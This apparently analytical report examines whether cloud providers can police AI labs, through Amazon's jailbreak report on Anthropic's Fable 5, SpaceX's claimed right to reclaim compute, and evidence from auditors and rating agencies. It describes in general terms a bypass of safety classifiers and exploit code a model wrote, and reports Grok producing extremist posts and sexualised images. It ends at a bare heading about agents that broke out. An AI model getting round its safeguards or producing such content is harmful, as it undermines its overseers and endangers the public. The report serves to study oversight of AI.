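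Kahn (2026) gives the obvious reply in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a weakness before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses to exploit. Whether the flaw was dangerous therefore depends on how much it added to what attackers could already do.

Anthropic says Fable added nothing, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the recall, did not mention this code. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests are the best evidence that the flaw was minor, although they come from the company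 with the most to lose.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument about other models. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures support a general claim about what AI models can do more than a judgement of Amazon's findings.

Officials disagreed with Anthropic. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), Sacks wrote that both the government and the trusted partner considered the jailbreak serious. He said he found it hard to understand how Anthropic could promote Mythos as a "cyberweapon" and then call a way into it minor. Another official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they hadn't reached Mythos's level.

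The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic was describing what this bypass exposed, while the officials seem to have been worried about what it implied for the next one, because Fable is Mythos with safeguards and Amazon had bypassed part of those safeguards within two days. Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user could get past them into that margin and still be far from anything dangerous. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

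According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own tests because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but it would be stronger if CAISI had published its findings. However, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. That would have made the flaw much more urgent, but nobody has published evidence for it, and Anthropic said the White House never mentioned it.

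Moussouris predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

### What did officials ask Anthropic to do?

Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused." A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they wouldn't specify. Officials say they first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* links the 90-minute deadline to the later written order instead of the call, but the call fits the other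 accounts better.

Both descriptions could be broadly accurate, since more than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter. But Anthropic could hardly have repaired the flaw that afternoon. It trained the new classifier during the next two weeks of talks, so in practice the government was asking for a withdrawal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A pause of a few days would certainly have harmed Anthropic less than what happened, but by pausing, Anthropic would have conceded that officials could recall a product by telephone without giving written reasons.

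### Why did Amazon report it?

Amazon warned Anthropic first, worried about similar models from other companies, and spoke up despite some harm to its own interests, as we would expect if its concern about security was sincere. However, there are no reports that it stopped offering Fable on its own cloud, which would have been a natural step for a seller that thought the model dangerous. It had only a couple of days to act, and may have been waiting for Anthropic's reply.

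Amazon may also have felt an obligation to the government as a customer. It runs computing services for many public bodies, and its statement mentioned both public-sector and private customers. Such an obligation would explain why Amazon answered officials candidly and then kept quiet about it, if Politico's version is correct. The explanation fits less well if Jassy raised the matter himself. A supplier that wants to please the government might also be too ready to tell officials what they already believe about a lab they dislike, and Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

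Some analysts suspected a commercial motive. In Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026), David Linthicum says Amazon will often see Anthropic as "the enemy", and Dion Hinchcliffe says Amazon is losing the race to build the best models and so isn't hurt much if the leader has a setback. A company trying to damage a rival would probably exaggerate the flaw, focus on that rival and push for lasting restrictions. Going to the government so soon after the release fits that pattern. But Jassy complained about every lab's models, and Amazon stepped back from the negotiations and later helped Anthropic review the evidence.

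The commercial gain would also have been small. Hinchcliffe's point weakens this explanation, because few customers leaving Claude would have chosen Nova. Amazon might have kept some of them by selling them OpenAI's models, but it would have lost fees on Claude and endangered its much larger investment in Anthropic. Gains on that investment had supplied more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, and Amazon put another $10 billion into Anthropic's non-voting shares between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

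Amazon could instead have been protecting itself. Once its researchers had written down what they found, staying silent was risky, especially if someone later used Fable on Amazon's cloud to attack a bank or hospital. A company worried about blame would tell the lab, make sure the authorities knew, and then keep its distance. This explanation fits nearly everything Amazon did, but it is hard to test because it would also fit the behaviour of almost any careful company. It also predicts that Amazon would have paused its own sales of Fable, since it could have been blamed for those too.

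An attempt to sabotage Anthropic seems the least likely of these explanations, mainly because Amazon had so much to lose. The available facts don't show which of the other three is right, and Jassy may well have had all of them in mind.

The export controls don't settle the question either, because Jassy didn't choose them and may not have expected them. If he thought there was a 1% chance of an order that would take 5% off Anthropic's value, the expected loss on a 14% stake would have been about $68 million at the May valuation of $965 billion, a small sum for Amazon. At a 50% chance, it would have been $3.4 billion. A company protecting its investment could therefore have acted the same way as one willing to sacrifice it, as long as it expected officials to arrange a quiet repair. That expectation may also explain why Amazon spoke up when the share-price calculation suggested it would stay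 silent.

Even the call is weak evidence of Amazon's motive. Suppose someone initially thinks public-spirited and self-interested motives are equally likely. They estimate that Amazon would have made the call in 60% of such cases if its motive were public-spirited, and in 40% if it were self-interested. Learning that Jassy called should raise their confidence in the public-spirited motive only from 50% to 60%.

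### What would have made the report credible?

Amazon's motive matters less if independent testers can repeat its work, because they should get the same results whether Amazon was worried or greedy. But neither side had much reason to trust the other's reviewer. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at the findings before the order, but the agency had less than a day and already wanted export controls. Anthropic chose its own outside expert, Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to an Axios report cited by Kahn.

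CAISI was better placed to judge because it had technical staff and owned no shares in any company. It could have repeated the tests with both companies present and published a short summary once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. The procedure didn't require this. Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said they didn't have to.

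The report also should have compared Fable with other companies' models. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tried the same requests on Mythos and on Claude Opus, another Anthropic model. Testing Amazon's Nova and the OpenAI models it sells would have shown officials how unusual Fable's behaviour was.

A wider comparison would also have helped with a bias that repeating the tests can't detect. A company that examines a rival's models more closely than its own will find more flaws in them, and all of those flaws may be real. Amazon could address this by applying the same tests to every model it sells and letting an outside auditor see the results, including those it chose not to report.

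Officials relied on Amazon's judgement of how serious the flaw was, so Amazon had a conflict of interest even in Davis's strict sense. Sacks called it a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" (the US government), but Amazon also owned part of Anthropic and sold competing models. Amazon could have attached a page to its report listing its financial interests in each lab, its rival products, who had requested the tests and when it had told Anthropic. Officials presumably knew about the investments, but the page would have made it much easier to resolve the dispute over whether they had asked for feedback.

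Anthropic also needed a fair chance to respond. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal remedy for a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the problem. Amazon told Anthropic first, but Jassy was talking to the White House within two days of the release. With a model as capable as Mythos, a deadline of several weeks might be too long. A deadline of a few days, with an exception for flaws that attackers were already using, would have shown officials whether Anthropic was taking the report seriously.

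Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score high on ease of discovery, because the method was simple and newspapers soon described it. The overall score would depend on how the four parts are weighted, and the four companies named as drafting the scale are Anthropic and three companies that supply it, own stakes in it and compete with it. It would be better for CAISI, or another body with no stake in the labs, to set the weights.

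## The power to cut off a lab's compute

Amazon took its concern about Fable 5 to officials and is not known to have withheld any computing capacity from Anthropic. A month earlier, Elon Musk had said that his company SpaceX, which had just leased Anthropic a data centre, could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. A provider with that power could enforce a safety rule without having to persuade a regulator.

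### What Musk claimed and what the companies filed

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's AI lab, xAI, had built it to train Grok. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX could spare the data centre partly because its engineers had trouble linking it to newer ones and working with its mix of chip generations.

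Three months after calling Anthropic "evil," Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff and was impressed. He said SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" from any whose AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity." In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Willison (2026) reprinted the posts and called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

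No public filing is known to contain such a right. The companies' press release didn't mention it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did. Two weeks later, SpaceX described the agreements in its prospectus, in a passage Willison quoted. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Neither this passage nor Anthropic's October description of the exit terms mentions safety as a ground for leaving.

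SpaceX has not filed the agreements themselves, so they could include a clause that neither company has described. In May, staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX answered that it didn't have to, because it was not substantially dependent on the deal. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice, it said, and it could "easily" give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

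The companies have since enlarged the deal and pushed back the earliest date either can leave. Under the terms Anthropic published in October, neither can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Each agreement can then end after 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. If Anthropic's AI began to harm humanity today, these terms would let SpaceX end the first agreement in about four months, but not stop supplying Anthropic completely for nearly six. Any power to cut off supply sooner in an emergency would have to be in another clause.

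Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting the capacity back. In late May he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term and "might need [the capacity] back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a reasonable transition off the capacity. In another post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all.

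That reason seems weaker now than in May, because SpaceX has come to rely on Anthropic's rent. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and overtook the US government as its largest customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November Musk told staff that renting out chips was a better business than Grok, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). He also said publicly that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts.

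*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 52% of SpaceX's revenue came from its AI unit, which includes Grok and the coding tool Cursor as well as compute rented to Anthropic and Google. Some press accounts treat the whole 52% as rental revenue. Rentals alone should pass half of SpaceX's revenue soon. Anthropic expects its payments to reach the full $3.1 billion a month in December, and Google's contract is for $920 million a month. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the two rivals would supply about 56% of the total and Anthropic alone about 43%. Cape Fear Advisors' figure of 63% is higher, apparently because it compares Anthropic's full payments with revenue that doesn't yet include all of them.

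### The claimed right as a safety rule

Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide whether Anthropic had harmed humanity. Few people at SpaceX could overrule him. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained in a letter to the company that he would hold most of the votes and control the election of the whole board. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, said the risk was less about the provision than "who's running the provision," and gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years.

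The standard is very loose. "Actions that harm humanity" could mean helping someone build a biological weapon or putting translators out of work. Musk didn't say whether a hacker's misuse of Claude would count, or whether the harm must already have happened. A provider looking for a reason to end the arrangement could quote Anthropic's own prospectus, in which the company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

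Musk also didn't say what evidence SpaceX would need before cutting off Anthropic's compute. Heim and colleagues explained that a company that rents out chips can measure how heavily they are used, but normally can't read the model or its users' conversations. SpaceX would therefore probably learn of a harm from the news. Musk may have learned something about Anthropic's intentions from his week of meetings, but the meetings were no substitute for testing a model, and he announced no plan to repeat them.

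He didn't mention notice or an appeal either. SpaceX can write much clearer exit terms when a customer insists, as its June contract with Google shows. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, if SpaceX didn't deliver about 110,000 chips by 30 September, it would have a month's grace, after which Google could end the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee.

| | Musk's claimed right | Published exit from the Anthropic agreements | Google's exit if SpaceX delivers late |
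|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | SpaceX | Either company | Google |
| Ground | Anthropic's AI harms humanity | None needed | Chips not delivered by 30 September 2026 |
| Warning | None stated | 90 days, from early 2027 | One month to catch up |
| Milder option | None stated | None stated | Fewer chips at a lower fee |
| Can an outsider check the ground? | Hardly | There is nothing to check | Yes, with access to the delivery records |

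Safety is harder to define than a delivery date, but a contract could still name events that an outsider can verify. For example, a lab might release a model after failing a test it had agreed to pass, refuse an agreed inspection, or miss a deadline to fix a flaw that an independent laboratory had confirmed.

SpaceX has already had one possible occasion to use the right it claims. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's two most capable models as a security risk. SpaceX is not known to have threatened to withdraw any compute, and by October it had agreed to supply Anthropic with about two and a half times as much, measured by the monthly fee. It may have judged the flaw minor, thought that Anthropic had dealt with the danger by switching the models off, or never considered the question. Because the rule has no procedure, outsiders cannot tell which.

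### Why nobody could check a safety reason

Suppose SpaceX gives notice in spring 2027 and Musk says that Claude has become dangerous. SpaceX might also want the chips for Grok, or have found a customer who would pay more. SpaceX can end the contract without proving anything, so no court or arbitrator would have to decide whether Claude was dangerous. Anthropic could dispute the claim, but it would still lose the chips even if it proved Musk wrong.

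SpaceX's claim that it left for safety reasons would be weak evidence of a real danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a given year there is a 5% chance that SpaceX leaves because of a real danger and a 30% chance that it leaves for commercial reasons, and that it would blame safety in half of the commercial cases because that sounds better. Three-quarters of its safety explanations would then be false. If it first had to satisfy an arbitrator who accepted every true explanation and rejected nine out of ten false ones, about three-quarters of the accepted explanations would be true.

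The opposite problem could be worse for the public. A provider that found real evidence of danger could stop supplying the lab without disclosing it, and say only that it needed the capacity. That would avoid a fight with the lab and questions about how long the provider had known. The lab would then rent compute from another supplier that didn't know about the danger.

The threat of an unexplained exit deters dangerous behavior only to the extent that such behavior makes the exit more likely. If losing SpaceX would cost a lab $10 billion, and the chance of losing it is 30% when the lab behaves safely and 35% when it behaves dangerously, dangerous behavior adds only $0.5 billion to the lab's expected loss. It would add $5 billion if the supplier never left for commercial reasons but cut off dangerous labs half the time. SpaceX's freedom to leave at any time therefore weakens its threat to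 cut off a lab over safety, although it makes Anthropic more anxious to please SpaceX in other ways, such as on price.

### Cases where providers withdrew service or kept it

In January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services (AWS) told Parler, a social network popular with the American right, that it would suspend the network's account late the next day. AWS said that Parler couldn't reliably remove posts that incited violence, and that it had sent Parler 98 examples over several weeks. Parler went offline and sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, finding that the contract let AWS act at once. Parler returned in mid-February with another host.

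AWS had little to lose by cutting off Parler, a small customer in which it had no known stake. Parler accused AWS of protecting Twitter, a much larger customer that had recently signed a new contract, but the judge found very little evidence for this. The posts were public, so anyone could check AWS's examples and disagree with it. Even so, the court didn't rule on Parler's request until eleven days after the shutdown, too late to be much use as an appeal for a business that depends on being online.

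Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. In May, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people. After the August report it hired outside lawyers, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, including how much storage the unit used.

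Microsoft neither owned nor competed with this customer, but it had a valuable relationship with the Israeli government, and employees had been protesting against that relationship for months. Microsoft kept supplying other services, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre and, according to sources, planned to use AWS. The sanction made clear what Microsoft was willing to host, but it may not have stopped the surveillance. The case also suggests that a provider's ordinary records can help it confirm misuse once someone else has told it what to look for.

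In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the lab refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, first announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting chips to Anthropic.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept Anthropic as a customer and kept selling Claude, except for work for the department. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that the formal designation allowed this, and Google and Amazon took a similar view. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. All three had invested in Anthropic or pledged to, but they also wanted to keep selling to the military, so each had competing interests.

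The three cases are only weak evidence that providers drop customers they can do without and defend those they own. The providers were probably right about the law in the Pentagon case, and a cloud company with no shares in Anthropic might have read the order the same way. None of the three providers had said that it thought Claude unsafe. No major provider is known to have suspended a frontier lab on safety grounds, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would.

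### Would a provider carry out the threat?

SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other users for the chips Anthropic rents. If so, it could cut Anthropic off to enforce a safety rule without losing much revenue. But SpaceX said this when the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic now pays $3.1 billion a month, and few companies could replace a tenant of that size, so SpaceX may depend on Anthropic more than it told the regulator. There is at least some other demand, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he would lease SpaceX capacity, according to Faisal. But SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter alone, and it would lose Anthropic's rent for every month the chips stood empty.

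If Amazon cut Anthropic off entirely, it would have even more to lose on its Anthropic shares than in the fees Anthropic pays for compute. A threat to do so is therefore hard to believe, except in an emergency so obvious that the shares were already collapsing or the government had ordered Amazon to act.

A cut-off might also fail to stop the dangerous work. Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If SpaceX withdrew that capacity, Anthropic would decide what to cut, and it could tighten limits on subscribers while continuing to train a more dangerous model on chips from Amazon or Google. One supplier can reduce a lab's total compute, but it can't shut down a model that also runs on other suppliers' chips.

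The loss would still hurt Anthropic. Many of its agreements for future capacity depend on the supplier first finding money, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that carry such conditions or can be cancelled, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. SpaceX can withdraw months before much of the replacement capacity arrives. It could do real damage in that period, so a threat to withdraw would be effective whether or not it concerned safety.

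### Smaller sanctions, with notice and appeal

A provider's threat to penalize a lab is more credible if carrying it out would hurt the provider much less than the lab. When Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5, it could have stopped selling the model on its cloud until Anthropic responded. Amazon would have lost some fees for a few days, but it could have kept selling the other Claude models and shown that it took its own finding seriously. Customers could still have bought Fable from Anthropic or another cloud, so the pause would have worked mostly as a public warning. It would have been much stronger if Google and Microsoft had joined, but competitors who agree not to sell a rival's product risk an antitrust case.

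A provider could also hold back new capacity while leaving existing machines alone. This would slow a growing lab without interrupting service. However, a provider trying to weaken a rival would do the same, and could blame construction delays. A freeze is only useful as a safety measure if the provider gives the lab written notice of it, with the evidence and the conditions for ending it. For some problems it may be enough to demand better protection against theft, or to slow a single suspicious job during an investigation, as Heim and colleagues suggested.

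A provider's notice has to give the reason for the cutoff as well as the date. SpaceX's 90 days' notice would give Anthropic time to look for other chips but no information about what to fix, while AWS gave Parler detailed complaints and then about a day to leave. For most safety problems, a lab needs to know the complaint and have a reasonable time to answer it. If attackers are already using a flaw, the provider should be able to suspend the affected service first and justify the suspension within days.

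An appeal would have to be almost as fast. The contract could name an arbitrator with technical staff, who would have a week to restore the service, narrow the suspension or confirm it. Lawyers and confidentiality terms could stretch this to months, so the contract should also specify what evidence the arbitrator may see. If the provider had acted recklessly, it would owe the lab compensation. If the lab was at fault, any fine should go to someone other than the provider, which may already be gaining customers from the suspension. The provider should also have to keep the lab's chips away from its own model team until the arbitrator rules. Otherwise, a shortage of chips would give it a reason to find the lab unsafe.

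## Overlooking problems: evidence from monitors with a stake

If a provider overlooks a safety problem, an arbitrator has nothing to review. Outsiders can't count the reports a company decided not to make, and they have very few AI cases to study. Pollution control and bond rating offer better evidence because researchers have compared monitors' reports with what others found about the same factory or bond.

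### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

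For those 233 factories, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors and reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

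Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. When the colleges measured the same factories, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

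Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

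The experiment tested the effect of fees and of the client's power to take them elsewhere, but not of shares or rival products. It also didn't isolate the effect of fees, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses had a separate effect, although this comparison wasn't randomised.

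### When bond issuers became the paying customers

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too.

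S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or that had lower credit quality. In a summary of their research, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, enough to lower an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save it $51,000 a year in 1974. This distortion is much milder than the one in Gujarat, but the study comes closer to isolating the effect of fees because the main change was who paid.

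The higher ratings may also have been better informed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and found that the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. Those agencies also became more accurate and timely about defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid, perhaps because companies tell more to an agency they have a contract with. Both findings could be right if S&P learned things that justified some of its higher ratings and was simply generous with others. Better information could explain why ratings rose for risky companies, where private knowledge is most useful, but it less easily explains why they rose with the expected fee.

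A cloud provider may likewise learn reassuring things about a lab through their business relationship, so a provider that seldom complains isn't necessarily biased.

Changing who pays may also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want high returns from bonds that regulators will still treat as safe.

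### When the agency's shareholders own the companies it rates

Moody's became a listed company in 2000. Over the next decade, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. Both also held shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of these two shareholders' important holdings more favourably than its rivals S&P or Fitch did.

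An earlier version of the study, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), found that Moody's rated the linked companies' bonds 0.467 notches higher relative to S&P, among 9,550 new bonds issued from 2001 to 2010. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A2 to A1. A full notch lowered the interest on an average bond by about $400,000 a year, so the typical favour was worth a little under half that.

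Moody's was also slower to downgrade these companies, taking 71 days longer than S&P where both agencies eventually made the same downgrade. There was no significant difference for upgrades. The delay in downgrades is the closest these studies come to measuring whether monitors keep quiet about problems.

The favouritism grew with the size and length of the shareholder's investment, and Kedia and colleagues found no sign of it before Moody's was listed. They also tested whether Moody's rated the linked companies more favourably because it knew more about them. The favoured companies were no less likely to default, by a standard estimate, and investors reacted no more strongly when Moody's changed their ratings, so better information is a weaker explanation here than for S&P's switch in 1974. A preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, used a different method and also found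 lasting inflation in the ratings of Berkshire's companies. Moody's said in a statement carried by the Financial Times that such ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings.

The listing may also have made Moody's more lenient towards all issuers. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), by the same three researchers, found that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers in general. Comparing linked with unlinked companies helps to separate the shareholders' influence from this general change.

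The study isolates the effect of share ownership, but the financial tie was indirect. Berkshire owned part of both Moody's and the company being rated, and Moody's itself gained nothing directly when that company paid less interest. Amazon gains directly when Anthropic's shares rise, so it has a stronger motive to overlook problems, though its security researchers may not share that motive.

Neither the auditors nor the agencies sold a product that competed with the ones they judged. The studies are evidence that fees and shares can bias a monitor towards leniency, but they can't show whether selling a rival product would offset that bias, as it partly did in the invented suspension example.

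### Reputation as a restraint

In April 2009, Moody's cut Berkshire Hathaway's credit rating by two notches from the top grade, although Berkshire was then its largest shareholder (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). S&P, Moody's main competitor, kept Berkshire at its highest grade until early 2010, so Moody's was quicker to downgrade its own largest owner. Investors around the world followed Berkshire's finances and would have noticed an overly generous rating. The bonds of a company in which Berkshire held a few per cent attracted less attention, so concern for its reputation may have given Moody's less reason to rate them accurately.

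Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested in 2003 whether credit rating agencies delayed downgrades to please important clients. If they did, bond investors should have seen those downgrades coming well in advance. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this and concluded that agencies cared more about their reputations than about pleasing those clients. Their data ended in 2002, before the agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis.

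Reputation also seems to discipline rating agencies less when competition increases. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Kedia and colleagues, found that ratings from both Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch grew. A good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects smaller profits from it. Judging AI models is a tiny part of a cloud provider's business, and its customers care much more about reliable machines and confidentiality. A provider worried about its reputation might therefore say less about a lab.

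### How cloud providers differ from auditors

Auditors and rating agencies are paid to assess each factory or bond and record a judgement, so someone can later check whether it was false. A cloud provider has no such task and normally can't read a lab's code or data. If it fails to report a dangerous model, the most likely reason is that it didn't know the model was dangerous.

The comparison is closer for a provider that tests a lab's model before reselling it, as Microsoft and Amazon do. It would be closer still if governments gave providers the regulatory role that Heim and colleagues propose.

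Even then, the bias could be smaller or larger than in these studies. A strict cloud provider has less to fear from its client than an auditor in Gujarat does, because Anthropic can't quickly replace Amazon, whereas a factory could easily find a more lenient auditor. But Moody's favoured certain companies even though investors could see S&P's rating of the same bond, and Kedia and colleagues expected the problem to be worse for complicated financial products, many of which only one agency rated. AI models probably resemble those products more than they resemble ordinary bonds. Delay would also do more damage. Moody's lag of 71 days is more than three times the length of the Fable 5 episode, which took 22 days from the model's release to its return.

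### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company released it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval.

The New York Times reported this in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after users reported that Bing was behaving strangely. According to Microsoft, a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the version it released in early 2023.

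OpenAI's independent directors learned about the missed approval from an employee rather than from management. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that the employee stopped one of the directors as that director was leaving a six-hour board meeting.

In this case the provider skipped a check on its own product, and the lab's managers didn't tell the people who were supposed to oversee them. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for compute and money, and Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. That gave OpenAI's managers a reason to avoid a quarrel with Microsoft, but there is no evidence that they acted on it. They may have thought the test too small to mention, and it isn't known to have harmed anyone.

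A joint board is a weak check on a product that both of its parent companies want to launch. It is also hard to tell how often this board was strict, because there is no known public list of the releases it delayed or refused.

### Grok on Azure

Microsoft began selling xAI's Grok 3 on Azure in May 2025. Less than a week earlier, the version of Grok on the social network X had started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X.

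Microsoft kept Grok 3 on sale but became more cautious about Grok 4, which xAI released the same week. The Verge reported in August that Microsoft was testing it privately with a few customers, and Microsoft didn't offer it more widely until late September. In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Microsoft is not known to have withdrawn its Grok models in response.

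Microsoft had no known stake in xAI and sold models that competed with Grok, so the incentives described earlier should have made it fairly willing to act. It delayed one new model by about eleven weeks, which lost it some sales and avoided a public accusation.

Microsoft kept selling the older model, but that is weak evidence that it overlooked a danger. The offensive posts and images came from xAI's own service, which used xAI's instructions and tools, while businesses on Azure used Grok with Microsoft's content filters. Microsoft could test the Azure version and may have found that it behaved acceptably, but it was much less able to judge what people were doing with Grok on X.

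### Who hosted the agents that broke out in 2026

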